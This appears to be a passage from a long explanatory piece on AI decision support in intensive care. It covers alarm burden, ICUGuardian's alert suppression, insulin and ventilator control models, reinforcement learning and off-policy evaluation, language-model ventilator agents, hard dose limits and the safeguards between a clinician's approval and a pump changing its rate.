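Predictive alerts add very little to the total number of alarms. At the Australian rate, a full 20-bed unit would have about 25,000 monitor and ventilator alarms a day, and the weaker model in the earlier example would add 55 alerts, or 0.2%. But each alert takes longer to deal with. A nurse can often dismiss an alarm after a glance at the patient, whereas checking a warning about something that hasn't happened yet means looking through trends, drugs and laboratory results. If each check took three minutes, 55 alerts would take nearly three hours of staff time a day.

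The model's alerts also add to the monitor's alarms. If the model is right about Ms Reid and nobody acts in time, her nurse gets the alert and then the monitor's alarm for the same fall in pressure. If the model is wrong, the nurse gets an extra alert that needs no action. A model that reassesses her every hour, or every 20 seconds, can also repeat the same warning many times while nothing changes.

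### ICUGuardian and the repeated alert

Repeated alerts are a natural place to start cutting, because staff often already know about the problem. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes ICUGuardian, a system that keeps a record of the alerts it has sent. It runs on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, and reassesses each patient every hour. One component turns the clinicians' instructions and published guidelines into a monitoring plan. Another keeps a running record of the patient's condition and treatments, and a third uses that record to propose alerts. Fixed rules then determine whether each proposed alert is sent. Two other components write summaries and answer clinicians' questions.

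Yang and colleagues tested the system on records of 100 past ICU stays from three American databases. They replayed each stay hour by hour and hid everything later than the simulated time. The replay covered 317.5 patient-days and 7,742 hourly decisions, and it contained 442 events for the systems to catch:

- 175 cases of multi-organ deterioration, defined by standard criteria for organ failure, sepsis and kidney injury
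- 206 single measurements that crossed a limit, such as a mean arterial pressure below 65 on two consecutive readings
- 61 new treatments, namely vasopressors, ventilation through a breathing tube, continuous kidney replacement therapy or blood products

The table shows the results for multi-organ deterioration, which came from one database of 50 stays. Recall is the share of events that a method detected.

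| Method | Recall | Alerts per detected event |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule, checked every hour | 84.6% | 45.3 |
| Threshold rule with a 12-hour silence after each alert | 69.7% | 5.9 |
| One language-model agent (Qwen3.5) | 13.1% | about 10 |
| ICUGuardian, also using Qwen3.5 | 71.4% | 2.6 |

The plain threshold rule caught the most events, but it sent an alert every hour while a criterion was met. Over the 50 stays, it sent about 6,700 alerts, or roughly 40 per patient per day. With the 12-hour silence, the rule sent nearly 90% fewer alerts but missed 26 of the 148 events it had caught before. ICUGuardian had about the same recall as the silenced rule but sent fewer than half as many alerts, around two per patient per day.

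The single agents each used one language model for the whole job, with the same records and general tools. Yang and colleagues tried five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All had calculators for the relevant scores, which compare several organs with their earlier state, but none detected more than 22.3% of multi-organ events. The agents could keep notes, but they had no maintained record of the patient's course and often had to reconstruct it each hour.

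Memory also helped predict treatment. ICUGuardian anticipated 78.7% of the 61 new treatments with 271 alerts, while the Qwen3.5 agent anticipated 41.0% with 876. Among the single agents, GPT-5.5 used alerts most efficiently, anticipating 54.1% with about 480. No guideline-based rule or conventional machine-learning model anticipated half of the treatments, and the two machine-learning models with the highest recall needed 72 and 128 alerts per detected treatment. On single measurements, ICUGuardian detected 97.6% with 1.2 alerts each.

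Several choices in the test make these results look better than a working unit could expect. An alert for deterioration counted as a detection even if it came up to two hours after the event began, so the 71.4% includes late recognition as well as prediction. In two of the databases, laboratory results were available from the time of sampling, before clinicians would have had them. The threshold rule used only the latest reading at each hourly check, whereas a real monitor checks continuously. Yang and colleagues also favoured stays that contained events, so a smaller share of alerts would probably be right in an ordinary mix of patients.

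Even with these advantages, 195 of the 271 treatment alerts (72%) matched no treatment that the study counted. For 128 of them, staff never started the treatment during the recorded stay. When 83 of those 128 alerts fired, a relevant measurement was abnormal, so some may have been reasonable warnings about patients whom staff chose to manage differently.

Three ICU physicians rated the timing of 46 alerts, and 82.6% of the ratings were acceptable or better. The median alert came 4.8 hours before staff started treatment. The timing is encouraging, but every alert in the review was paired with a treatment the patient received. The 82.6% therefore can't be applied to alerts that weren't followed by treatment, which are the most likely to tire staff.

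### What suppression can hide

ICUGuardian makes two checks before it sends an alert that a patient needs a treatment. It drops the alert if the record shows that the treatment is already running. It also drops the alert if it has already sent one about the same unresolved problem, unless new measurements show that the patient has got worse. Alerts about deterioration go through only the second check. A problem that resolves and then returns counts as new. If a patient is clearly declining, these rules allow a second alert sooner than a fixed silent period would. A fixed period is simpler and already in use. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes a ward-deterioration system that rechecks patients every 20 minutes and, after each page about a patient, holds back further pages about that patient for six hours.

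Because Ms Reid is already on noradrenaline, the first check would make ICUGuardian drop any warning that she needs a vasopressor, even if her dose of 0.05 micrograms was no longer enough. It could still report that her blood pressure had fallen below 65, but by then her monitor would also be sounding an alarm. The rules were designed to anticipate the need for new treatments, so a hospital that reused them for dose changes would suppress the alerts it wanted.

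The second check depends on somebody having read the first alert. ICUGuardian records when it sent an alert, but the published design has no step for staff to acknowledge it. If Ms Reid's nurse was with her other patient when the message came, the system would treat the problem as known and wait for Ms Reid to get worse before alerting again. The record can also be wrong if a nurse charts a change late, or if a pump has stopped while the drug record still shows it running. Of the 13 treatments that ICUGuardian missed, Yang and colleagues attributed only one to suppression. In seven others, the system had detected the abnormality but classified it as not yet meeting the criteria for treatment.

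A replay can't show how often these failures would happen on a live unit. No nurse received the alerts, so nobody could ignore one, respond too slowly or give an unnecessary drug because of it. The patients' recorded course was also fixed, so no patient could improve through earlier treatment. Yang and colleagues acknowledge these limits and note that replay also leaves out whatever staff saw at the bedside but didn't record. Fewer alerts should mean less fatigue, but the study measured only the alerts.

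### Other ways to reduce the burden

Hospitals can also grade alerts by urgency. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the New Jersey hospital group RWJBarnabas Health adjusted an oversensitive deterioration tool, then divided its score into green (0 to 30), yellow (31 to 59) and red (60 or higher). Findings from the children's ward indirectly support grading, since nurses responded to a potentially lethal rhythm in about a minute but took ten minutes to respond to other alarms. They could prioritize this way because the most urgent alarm was distinct. This benefit would be lost if most red alerts were false.

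A short delay before an alarm sounds filters out problems that correct themselves. In *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, a study outside intensive care, 28% of alarms were momentary, and alarms for low blood oxygen lasted 27 seconds on average. Waiting 30 seconds would have prevented many of them. The same wait removed many false alerts from the Hypotension Prediction Index during surgery, but losing 30 seconds matters more when a hypotension alert gives only two or three minutes' warning.

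Routing sends the alert to a particular person instead of everyone nearby. For *An Iterative, User-Centered Design of a Clinical Decision Support System*, Davidson, Ray and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten clinicians about a planned ICU system. The clinicians wanted alerts tailored to each role. A physician assistant said she gets so many chart alerts that she can lose track of them, but she thinks twice when a nurse comes to her with a concern. Only one of the ten was a nurse, so the study is weak evidence of what nurses, who hear most of the alarms, would prefer. If the chosen person is busy, a routed alert may go unanswered, so the system needs a rule for passing it on.

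Setting alarm limits for each patient would address a large source of unnecessary alarms. Arterial pressure accounted for 46% of the monitor alarms that staff in the Australian unit didn't act on. A patient whose doctor accepts a pressure of 60 will keep setting off an alarm set at 65 until somebody changes the limit. Staff seem to do this rarely. In the gynaecological unit, the limit differed from the factory or hospital preset in only 1.9% of the alarms about patients' vital signs. But a lowered limit that suits the patient tonight may be too low tomorrow.

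Training has had modest effects. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* compared ICU nurses' responses to alarms before and after they received a manual. The share of alarms they handled effectively, by checking the cause and acting on it or telling a doctor, rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. With the manual, they still silenced, ignored or delayed responding to more than half.

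*Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) found only 13 suitable publications, five of them reviews. The measures studied varied in benefit, combining several was not clearly better than using one, and there was little evidence that improvements lasted. Few of the studies examined whether staff became worse at spotting deterioration when there were fewer alarms.

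### Do alerts help patients?

The main outcome studies cover ward patients or inpatients in general. A ward patient may go hours between checks, so an alert can bring help much sooner. Ms Reid already has a nurse nearby and a doctor on the unit, so an alert can save less time.

The strongest evidence of benefit is SCREEN, a randomised trial that Arabi and colleagues report in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2024). Forty-five wards in five Saudi hospitals, with about 60,000 patients in total, switched on sepsis alerts in random order. The alerts used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. After adjustment for differences between the wards and periods, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower, in relative terms, with the alerts on. This suggests that a ward can benefit from a crude signal if staff have a clear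 response to it, but it doesn't show that a more elaborate model would do better.

Alerts about kidney injury had a worse result. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson and colleagues, 2021) randomised 6,030 inpatients at six American hospitals. When a patient's blood tests showed kidney injury, the software either alerted clinicians who opened the record or displayed nothing. Within 14 days, kidney injury had progressed, or the patient had needed dialysis or died, in 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the group without alerts.

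At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of those without alerts. These hospitals supplied only 765 patients, and differences between subgroups often arise by chance. The reason for the higher death rate is unclear. Still, an alert can prompt unnecessary treatment or draw attention away from a more serious problem, and the finding undermines the common assumption that, at worst, staff will ignore an informative alert.

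The Epic Deterioration Index, a widely used score for ward patients from the same supplier as the sepsis model, has had more favourable results, but in weaker study designs. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) covers four general medical wards at one academic hospital, where a score above a threshold prompted nurses and doctors to review the patient together. It compared patients just above the threshold with those just below it, who should have been about equally ill. The combined rate of emergency calls, ICU transfers and cardiac arrests was 10.4 percentage points lower among those just above (plausible range 0.8 to 20.1). This estimate applies only to patients near the threshold and can't show how alerts affect the sickest patients.

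In the 2026 study by Nahass and colleagues, the alert went straight to a rapid response team, critical care staff who come to deteriorating ward patients. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the 11 hospitals involved, reports that the software recalculated the score every 15 minutes and notified the team when a patient reached the highest risk category. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the death rate fell from 23.1% before the system to 18.6% afterwards, and the odds of death were 18% lower after adjusting for risk. The share of stays in which the team was called rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

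A hospital can't judge an alert by whether the number of emergency calls goes up or down, because fewer calls counted as success in the study of four wards, while here the extra calls were the treatment. The fall in deaths is large, but this study had no randomised control group, and other changes over the same years could account for some of it. The hospitals also trained staff and changed how they responded to deteriorating patients. RWJBarnabas Health attributes the benefit to this combination, and Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, said that the algorithm alone did not produce it. The study never tested the score separately, so its results don't show how much an ICU would benefit from buying only the score.

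## Turning a prediction into a treatment recommendation

An accurate prediction that Ms Reid's blood pressure will fall is not enough to decide how to treat her. The same trace and the same 80% risk could come from widening blood vessels, which call for more noradrenaline, or from bleeding or a slipped sensor, which do not. The prediction estimates what will happen if her care goes on as usual, but to recommend a treatment, the system must estimate how her course would differ between treatments. Her record can't show that difference because it contains only the course she had.

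Even a strong predictor may be a poor target for treatment. Lanspa, Dickerson and colleagues (2014), in *Coefficient of glucose variation is independently associated with mortality*, examined the records of 6,101 ICU patients who received intravenous insulin. Every 10% increase in the variability of a patient's blood glucose was associated with 23% higher odds of death within 30 days, after adjustment for age, severity of illness and episodes of low glucose. A model could use this variability to predict deaths, but steadying glucose might not prevent any. Unstable glucose may be only a sign of severe illness, and no study, including this one, had shown that it causes deaths.

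### Insulin doses from feedback and forecasts

The patients in that study had their insulin managed with eProtocol-insulin, a computer protocol that the American hospital group Intermountain Healthcare used in 14 ICUs. The first dose depends on the patient's glucose, in mg/dL, and weight, in kilograms:

starting rate (units per hour) = 0.0126 × glucose × weight / 70

If Ms Reid's glucose reaches 210 mg/dL, her starting rate is 0.0126 × 210 × 80 / 70, or 3.0 units an hour.

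After each later measurement, the protocol adds a correction to the old insulin rate. The correction depends on the old rate, the distance between the glucose and its target, and the difference between the observed and desired speed of change. An invented and much simpler rule illustrates this feedback. Suppose Ms Reid's glucose should fall by 30 mg/dL an hour, and the rule changes her insulin rate by 1% for each mg/dL an hour that the actual fall differs from this. If her glucose falls by only 10 mg/dL in the first hour, the rule raises her rate by 20%, from 3.0 to 3.6 units an hour. If it falls by 50, the rule lowers her rate to 2.4.

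Feedback responds to a problem only after it shows up in a measurement. If a nurse stops Ms Reid's liquid feed, her insulin rate becomes too high, but a rule that relies only on feedback won't lower it until her glucose falls. eProtocol-insulin makes some allowance for the calories a patient receives, but it has no detailed nutrition rules, and the hospitals stopped using it for patients fed in separate large portions. When glucose drops below 60 mg/dL, it stops the insulin and recommends concentrated glucose. About 24% of the patients had at least one reading that low. Clinicians follow about 95% of the protocol's recommendations, so failure to follow them probably doesn't explain most of these episodes.

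The doctor chooses the glucose target, and the formula does not show whether that target is a good one. A large trial, NICE-SUGAR, found more deaths among patients whose doctors aimed for 80 to 110 mg/dL than among those with a target below 180. After the trial, most doctors at Intermountain raised their target from 95 to 115. Before it, a protocol that held patients precisely at 95 would have looked like a success.

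Space GlucoseControl, a system from the German company B. Braun, adds a forecast. Amrein, Ellmerer and colleagues (2011), in *Space GlucoseControl with the incorporated enhanced model predictive control algorithm*, describe its three connected pumps, one for insulin and two for nutrition. The software therefore receives the feeding rate directly. Its algorithm uses model predictive control, which generally works like this:

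1. A model of glucose and insulin estimates how strongly this patient responds to insulin, based on her earlier doses and readings.
2. The software forecasts her glucose under several possible insulin rates, given what she is being fed.
3. It proposes the rate whose forecast stays closest to the target.
4. When the next reading arrives, the software adjusts the model to fit it and repeats the calculation.

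If the nurse stops the feed, the forecast can drop at the next calculation, before the patient's glucose does. The system also proposes when to take the next blood sample, allowing a longer gap when its forecasts have been accurate. *Space GlucoseControl system for blood glucose control in intensive care patients* (Blaha, Barteczko-Grajek and colleagues, 2016) reports an average proposed gap of two hours between samples at 17 European centres. Staff decide whether to accept each proposed rate.

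A forecast fails when the patient changes in ways the model doesn't cover. A new infection or a dose of steroids can make insulin less effective within hours, and the model needs new readings to adjust. The system warns staff when a reading falls outside the predicted range, which happened with 4% of the 29,575 readings that Blaha and colleagues analysed. The cause can be a contaminated blood sample or a real change in the patient, so staff have to find out which before acting on the new rate.

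### Weighing harms with a model of the lungs

Ventilator settings have to balance benefits against harms. Large breaths remove carbon dioxide but can injure the lungs, and extra oxygen protects the brain and heart but is toxic in high concentrations. The Beacon Caresystem, which the Danish company Mermaid Care developed with researchers at Aalborg University, gives open-loop advice on these compromises. Its inputs include airway pressure and flow, the gases in the patient's breath, blood oxygen and blood samples. The software fits equations for gas exchange, blood acidity and lung stiffness to these measurements, then simulates how other settings would affect that patient.

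One of the simplest relationships in such a simulation is between the carbon dioxide level in the blood and the amount of fresh air that reaches the parts of the lung that exchange gas each minute. If the patient produces carbon dioxide at a constant rate, the two are inversely proportional. About 150 ml of each breath stays in the airways and doesn't reach those parts. Suppose Ms Reid's ventilator gives her 20 breaths a minute of 450 ml each, and her carbon dioxide is 45 mmHg.

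| Setting | Useful air per minute | Predicted carbon dioxide | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 ml, 20 breaths | 6.0 litres | 45 mmHg | Larger breaths strain the lungs |
| 360 ml, 20 breaths | 4.2 litres | 64 mmHg | Her blood becomes more acidic |
| 360 ml, 28 breaths | 5.9 litres | 46 mmHg | She has less time to breathe out |

The equations predict the effects but don't rank them. To rank them, Beacon gives each harm a penalty that grows as the harm gets worse, adds the penalties together, and searches for the settings with the lowest total. The penalties come from clinicians' judgement. A carbon dioxide level of 64 may be acceptable in exchange for gentler breaths in Ms Reid's case, but in a patient with a head injury it could dangerously raise the pressure in the skull.

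A clinician can check the advice by comparing the predicted carbon dioxide with the next blood sample. The main weakness is that the model is fitted to the patient's condition at the time of the measurements. If mucus then blocks part of her lung, the model will keep simulating the unblocked lung until new data correct it. The system also applies no penalty for effects that the equations leave out.

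### Learning from recorded treatment

Nobody has good equations for how a patient in septic shock will respond to every combination of fluid and vasopressor over several days. Offline reinforcement learning needs none. It looks for patterns in the records of past patients, using four ideas:

- **State:** a description of the patient at one point in time, such as her blood pressure, lactate and age.
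- **Action:** a treatment choice at that point, such as a dose or a ventilator setting.
- **Reward:** a number that scores the result, for example a positive number if she survives.
- **Policy:** a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every state.

The software estimates a value, Q, for each action in each state. Q is the total reward to expect after that action, with later rewards counting for less:

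Q(state, action) = average of [reward + γ × highest Q in the next state]

The discount γ is a number slightly below 1. Repeating this calculation many times over the records passes credit for the outcome back to earlier decisions. The learned policy then picks the action with the highest Q.

The AI Clinician of 2018 divided care for sepsis into four-hour steps. Komorowski and colleagues sorted patients into 750 states and allowed 25 actions, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The program received a reward only at the end, based on whether the patient survived. A nurse may adjust noradrenaline many times in four hours, so the program's advice was closer to a treatment plan than to the single dose change that Ms Reid's nurse has to approve.

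Researchers soon applied the method to ventilators. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* introduced VentAI in 2021, which also used four-hour steps and rewards based on mortality. VentAI recommended settings for breath size, oxygen concentration and the pressure left in the lungs after each breath out (PEEP), and it recommended changes more often than clinicians made them. *medR* (2026) uses the same framework for sepsis doses and these three ventilator settings. Its ventilator data exclude anyone ventilated for more than 14 days, so a policy trained on these data lacks direct evidence about patients with the longest illnesses.

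IntelliLung, the advisory system that a European project is developing, covers six settings and works in hourly steps. Its developers trained it on records of 12,572 patients and about 1.25 million hours of ventilation, with 26 variables describing each state. They decided against using death alone as the reward, because a patient can die of her underlying disease however well staff set the ventilator. The paper on the method, *IntelliLung*, defines the reward for each hour as:

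reward = range score − 1 + w × (ventilator-free days / maximum days)

The range score is the weighted share of seven measurements that lie within safe limits. Subtracting 1 removes any incentive to prolong ventilation to accumulate more hours with good scores. Ventilator-free days are the days a patient spends alive and off the ventilator within about a month, and w sets their weight.

The choice of measurements affects what the software recommends. Three of the seven concern oxygen in the blood, and together they carry half the weight. If Ms Reid's oxygen saturation were 98% and everything else were normal, all three would be above their upper limits and her range score would be 0.5. Many nurses would consider 98% a good reading, but the reward favours turning her oxygen down. That may well be right, though a clinician who sees only the proposed setting can't tell that it resulted from how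 the reward scores oxygen.

In tests, the Q values had a correlation of 0.37 with the range score under the new reward and −0.04 under a reward for survival alone. The survival-only version's Q values therefore barely reflected whether patients stayed within safe limits. This is evidence that the new reward steers the software towards the developers' goals, but it doesn't show whether those goals lead to better outcomes.

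### Estimating the value of an untried policy

Researchers use off-policy evaluation to estimate from recorded care how patients would have fared under a different treatment policy, because it would be unethical to treat patients according to an untested policy just to see how it performs.

One common method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. Suppose the records contain 100 patients in the same state as Ms Reid. Clinicians raised the noradrenaline in 20 of them, and the new policy would raise it 80% of the time. Each patient's weight is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action, divided by the probability that clinicians would choose it.

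| Recorded action | Patients | Survivors | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the dose | 20 | 16 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 80 | 64 |
| Left it unchanged | 80 | 56 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 20 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | | 100 | 78 |

Recorded survival was 72%, and the estimate for the new policy is 78%. When care involves a series of decisions, the weights for each step multiply. If patient i has a total weight wᵢ and a total reward Gᵢ, the estimated value of the policy is:

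V = Σ(wᵢ × Gᵢ) / Σwᵢ

This multiplication quickly reduces the number of patients who count towards the estimate. Three days of care in four-hour steps contain 18 decisions. If a policy always picks a single action and clinicians choose the same one 80% of the time, only about 2% of patients match it throughout (0.8 to the power of 18), and the rest get a weight of zero. At 50% agreement, about four patients in a million would match. Policies that allow several actions avoid the zero weights, but a few patients can still dominate. If one patient in 100 has a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, that patient has about half the total weight in the estimate.

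Confounding is harder to detect. Suppose nurses raised the dose only when they could see that a patient wasn't bleeding, and the database doesn't record bleeding. The 20 patients given the higher dose would then have done better anyway, but the calculation gives them four times the weight and attributes their survival to the noradrenaline. Confounding can also make a treatment look harmful. *VentAgent* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that aggressive ventilation may be associated with more deaths because doctors reserve it for the sickest patients. Adding more detail to the state reduces confounding but leaves fewer comparable patients in each state.

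Another method, fitted Q-evaluation, estimates Q for the new policy's own choices and averages it over patients' starting states. It doesn't need patients whose entire recorded treatment matches the policy. But where clinicians rarely did what the policy proposes, it has to extrapolate, and its estimates are often too high. The IntelliLung results show this problem. The developers trained three versions and scored how closely each one's choices resembled recorded care. Scores further below zero mean less resemblance.

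| Policy | Resemblance to recorded care | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | not applicable | −8.8 |
| HybridIQL | −0.38 | −6.9 |
| FactoredCQL | −28.5 | −5.4 |
| HybridEDAC | −38.1 | −3.0 |

All three versions appear to outperform the clinicians, but the estimated value is higher for versions that depart further from what clinicians do, so the highest estimate has the least evidence behind it. The developers favour HybridIQL, which has the smallest estimated gain and stays close to existing practice.

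They also found that turning a recommended range into a single number can undo this resemblance. HybridIQL's resemblance score fell from −0.38 to about −36 when they sorted its settings into ranges and then picked the most common value within each range. It fell to about −2,450 when they picked values at random within the ranges. A ventilator needs one number for each setting, so an evaluation of ranges doesn't apply to the number a clinician or the software finally sends.

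Evaluating a policy with several methods offers limited protection against error. *Leveraging transformer-based artificial intelligence*, a 2026 study of anaesthetic decisions in orthopaedic surgery, found higher estimated returns for its policy than clinicians achieved, both with weighted importance sampling and with a "doubly robust" method that combines weighting with a fitted model. This agreement makes some calculation errors less likely, but both methods use the same records and would miss the same unrecorded reasons for treatment. *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation* (Lee, Mahendra and Aswani, 2024) used matching, which can also balance only the factors the hospital recorded, and found that a human-readable decision tree did about as well as far more complex policies.

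VentAI's estimated return was 83.3, compared with 51.1 for clinicians, but this difference does not mean that 32 more patients in every hundred would survive.

### VentPilot and the extra ventilator-free days

VentPilot, a newer system from researchers in South Korea and the United States, also learns ventilator settings from records and accounts for intensive-care doctors' preferences. *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic commentary by Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, summarizes the main results. The study included 4,296 adults, 3,002 of whom supplied the development data. Patients whose recorded care more closely resembled VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in a test group of 283 in Seoul, and 3.1 more in a group of 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic.

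Nobody in the study received treatment guided by VentPilot. The software produced recommendations for past patients, and the researchers compared patients whose care happened to resemble those recommendations with patients whose care did not. The five-day difference would be a huge benefit if the advice caused it, but this comparison can't establish that.

An invented example shows how such a gap can arise even when the advice has no effect. Take 100 patients with mild lung disease, who average 20 ventilator-free days whatever their settings, and 100 with severe disease, who average 8. Suppose care matches the advice in 70 of the mild cases, because their ventilators are easy to manage, and in only 30 of the severe ones.

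- The 100 patients with matching care average (70 × 20 + 30 × 8) / 100 = 16.4 days.
- The other 100 average (30 × 20 + 70 × 8) / 100 = 11.6 days.

The advice causes none of the 4.8-day difference. The VentPilot researchers weighted their comparison to make the groups more alike, which would remove the difference if the records captured severity completely. But records can't capture everything that may lead a doctor to choose a setting, such as how a patient's chest moves or how she responded an hour earlier. Nonalgorithmic notes that statistical adjustment accounts only for measured differences.

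The same pattern at a second hospital on another continent makes a fluke less likely. It is much weaker evidence against confounding, because sicker patients are harder to manage everywhere. The researchers also reported a favourable fitted Q-evaluation, but this is a separate estimate, measured in units of their reward, and does not confirm the five days. To show a benefit, a trial would have to randomise patients, or whole intensive-care units, to care with or without the advice.

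IntelliLung's next step is a study in current patients, but it won't answer this question either. Its protocol, *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, defines the main outcome as the share of time that clinicians' own settings fall within the software's recommended ranges. Low agreement could mean that the advice is poor or that it is better than usual care. The study can still reveal advice that no clinician would follow, which is worth knowing before a trial. In 2024, Roggeveen, Hassouni and colleagues wrote in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* that bedside advice from reinforcement learning was "still far from reality", and the VentPilot and IntelliLung results still come from records.

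### Language-model agents

Large language models are trained on medical guidelines and textbooks, so they can propose ventilator settings without a reward function or a fitted model of the lungs. In *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) split the job among several agents, each a language model with a narrow task. Their system, VDSS, takes in the patient's measurements, current settings and earlier decisions, and can use images of the pressure and flow curves. One agent lists abnormalities, another sets goals, and a third decides whether to hold or adjust the current settings. For an adjustment, other agents propose new values, and fixed code checks them against safety limits and what the ventilator's mode allows. The clinician then accepts the proposal or rejects it with a reason, and a rejection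 sends the system back to the step at fault.

Li and colleagues tested VDSS on past records, asking it to predict the next setting clinicians chose. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, the average squared error was 0.343 for the model alone and 0.102 within VDSS. In a review of 100 decisions, clinicians' overall rating rose from 2.63 to 4.11 out of 5. Dividing up the work evidently helped. But the prediction test rewards copying clinicians, including their mistakes, and a high rating shows only that the advice looks sensible to an expert.

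VDSS also learns each clinician's habits. After every accepted proposal, it updates a profile of 12 preferences, such as small steps over bold ones or oxygen levels over comfort, and uses the profile to shape later advice. Over 100 decisions with one clinician, rejections tended to become less frequent. Adapting to the clinician could save time when several settings are equally safe, but it could also weaken the confirmation step. A doctor who habitually uses too much oxygen may get more and more proposals to do the same. The acceptance rate would rise even though her habit had contributed to the errors she is meant to catch.

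Slow decisions limit where agents like these could be used. VDSS took about five minutes per decision with small models running on a single graphics card, and at most just under 7% of runs failed to finish. Five minutes may be acceptable for ventilator settings that staff review every hour or so, but that would be too late for a drop in blood pressure predicted only two or three minutes ahead.

Hao and colleagues' VentAgent controls a simulated ventilator without waiting for a clinician. Some of its agents propose cautious, standard and aggressive settings, others criticise these proposals with regard to lung injury, oxygen or blood acidity, and a coordinator makes the final choice. Across 20 types of simulated patient, VentAgent was safer and more stable than conventional controllers and reinforcement learning. The simulator gives a fairer test of cause and effect than old records do, because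 changing a setting changes the simulated patient's course, but the simulated patients can respond only in ways that the simulator's equations allow.

VentAgent keeps each setting within numerical limits, but it also relies on an "audit" agent to check the other agents' reasoning. The auditor is a language model too, so it may make the same mistakes. The agents can also write a fluent, medically plausible reason for a bad setting, and a tired clinician might approve that setting more readily than if it came as a number alone.

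### Hard limits and abstention

A hard limit is a bound on a dose or setting that neither the model nor a routine approval can exceed. Suppose the limit on Ms Reid's noradrenaline is 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute. If a software error turns a recommendation of 0.07 into 0.7, the limit blocks the higher dose, whatever caused the error and even if her nurse quickly approves it. Limits are especially useful against rare, extreme errors, which tests on a few hundred past patients could easily miss.

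Dose limits do not prevent a wrong dose within the normal range. If Ms Reid is bleeding, a dose of 0.07 may raise the number on the monitor while delaying the transfusion she needs. A limit of 0.06 would block that dose, but it would also do so for a patient who needs it. Limiting the size of each change is not enough either. With a maximum step of 0.02, three quick approvals would take her from 0.05 to 0.11 unless a separate limit applies to the total.

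A small breath or a low oxygen concentration can be safe alone, but together they may leave a patient dangerously short of oxygen. In the version that chooses between ranges, the *IntelliLung* developers therefore allowed only combinations that clinicians had used in the recorded data, which cut the number of possible combinations from 26,880 to 1,870. However, a combination that suited one recorded patient stays available for every other patient, and the developers acknowledge that the software may still propose unsafe actions if the records contain them.

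A limit also needs a correct and recent measurement. eProtocol-insulin's rule to stop insulin below 60 mg/dL can't take effect until somebody draws a blood sample, and by then the patient's glucose may have been low for an hour.

Abstaining, or declining to make a recommendation, makes sense when an important measurement is missing or out of date, or when the patient is unlike those in the training data. The hold option in VDSS partly serves this purpose, since the system holds the settings both when they are acceptable and when there is too little evidence to justify a change. A clinician needs to know which reason applies, because the two call for very different responses and leaving the settings alone is risky when a patient is getting worse.

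Abstention works only if the software can detect its own uncertainty. One approach trains several models and treats disagreement between them as a warning. HybridEDAC uses this disagreement to penalise uncertain actions, but its recommendations differed more from recorded care than those of the other two IntelliLung versions. Models trained on the same records can also make the same mistake. If Ms Reid were bleeding but the training records never mentioned bleeding, her data would resemble those of hundreds of earlier patients who did well on more noradrenaline. Nothing would trigger the software to abstain, and only someone who examined her could discover that the recommendation was wrong.

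## From the clinician's approval to the device's action

Suppose Ms Reid's nurse has examined her, found no bleeding or slipped sensor, and agrees that the noradrenaline should go from 0.05 to 0.07 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The nurse taps a screen to approve the change. The correct pump must then speed up from 3.0 to 4.2 ml an hour while the change still suits Ms Reid, and the nurse must be able to see that it has.

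### Nine steps to a new rate

The table shows how this command reaches the pump. Several of the safeguards appear in AAMI's *Emergency Use Guidance for Remote Control of Medical Devices* (2020). AAMI, an American association that writes standards for medical equipment, wrote the guidance so that staff could adjust ventilators and pumps from outside COVID-19 patients' rooms.

| Step | What can go wrong | Safeguard |
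|---|---|---|
| 1. Display the change | The nurse misreads the dose or its unit | Old and new rates side by side, with units and the time of the readings |
| 2. Identify patient and pump | The command goes to the wrong patient or the wrong drug | Barcodes on the patient, syringe and pump |
| 3. Approve | An unauthorised person approves, or a sleeve brushes the screen | Personal login and a deliberate second action |
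| 4. Recheck the patient | Her condition has changed since the calculation | Comparison with fresh readings |
| 5. Send | The network loses, delays, alters or repeats the command | A unique number, an expiry time and a check for corruption |
| 6. Check limits in the pump | A dangerous rate has passed every earlier check | A hard limit stored in the pump itself |
| 7. Change the rate | The pump runs, but a closed clamp blocks the drug | The pump's blockage alarm |
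| 8. Read back | The screen shows the requested rate, not the real one | "Not confirmed" on the screen until the pump reports its rate |
| 9. Record | Nobody can tell later who changed the rate, or why | A log of the readings, proposal, approver, command and result |

Identifying the right pump is hard because an intensive-care patient has so many. If a cable connects one control panel to one pump, it is clear which pump will respond. For control over a network, AAMI requires the manufacturer to show staff clearly which device they are controlling. Suppose Ms Reid's insulin pump is also running at 3.0 ml an hour. If the command reached it by mistake, her insulin would rise by 40%, and checking her identity and the pump's current rate would not reveal the error. The command therefore has to include the drug and its concentration as well as the patient and the pump.

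The pump's limits come from a drug library, a stored list of drugs with their usual concentrations and doses. Some limits only produce a warning, which a nurse can override. If an approved command crosses one of these limits, the pump should show the nurse the warning and wait for her response, because she approved the dose without seeing the warning.

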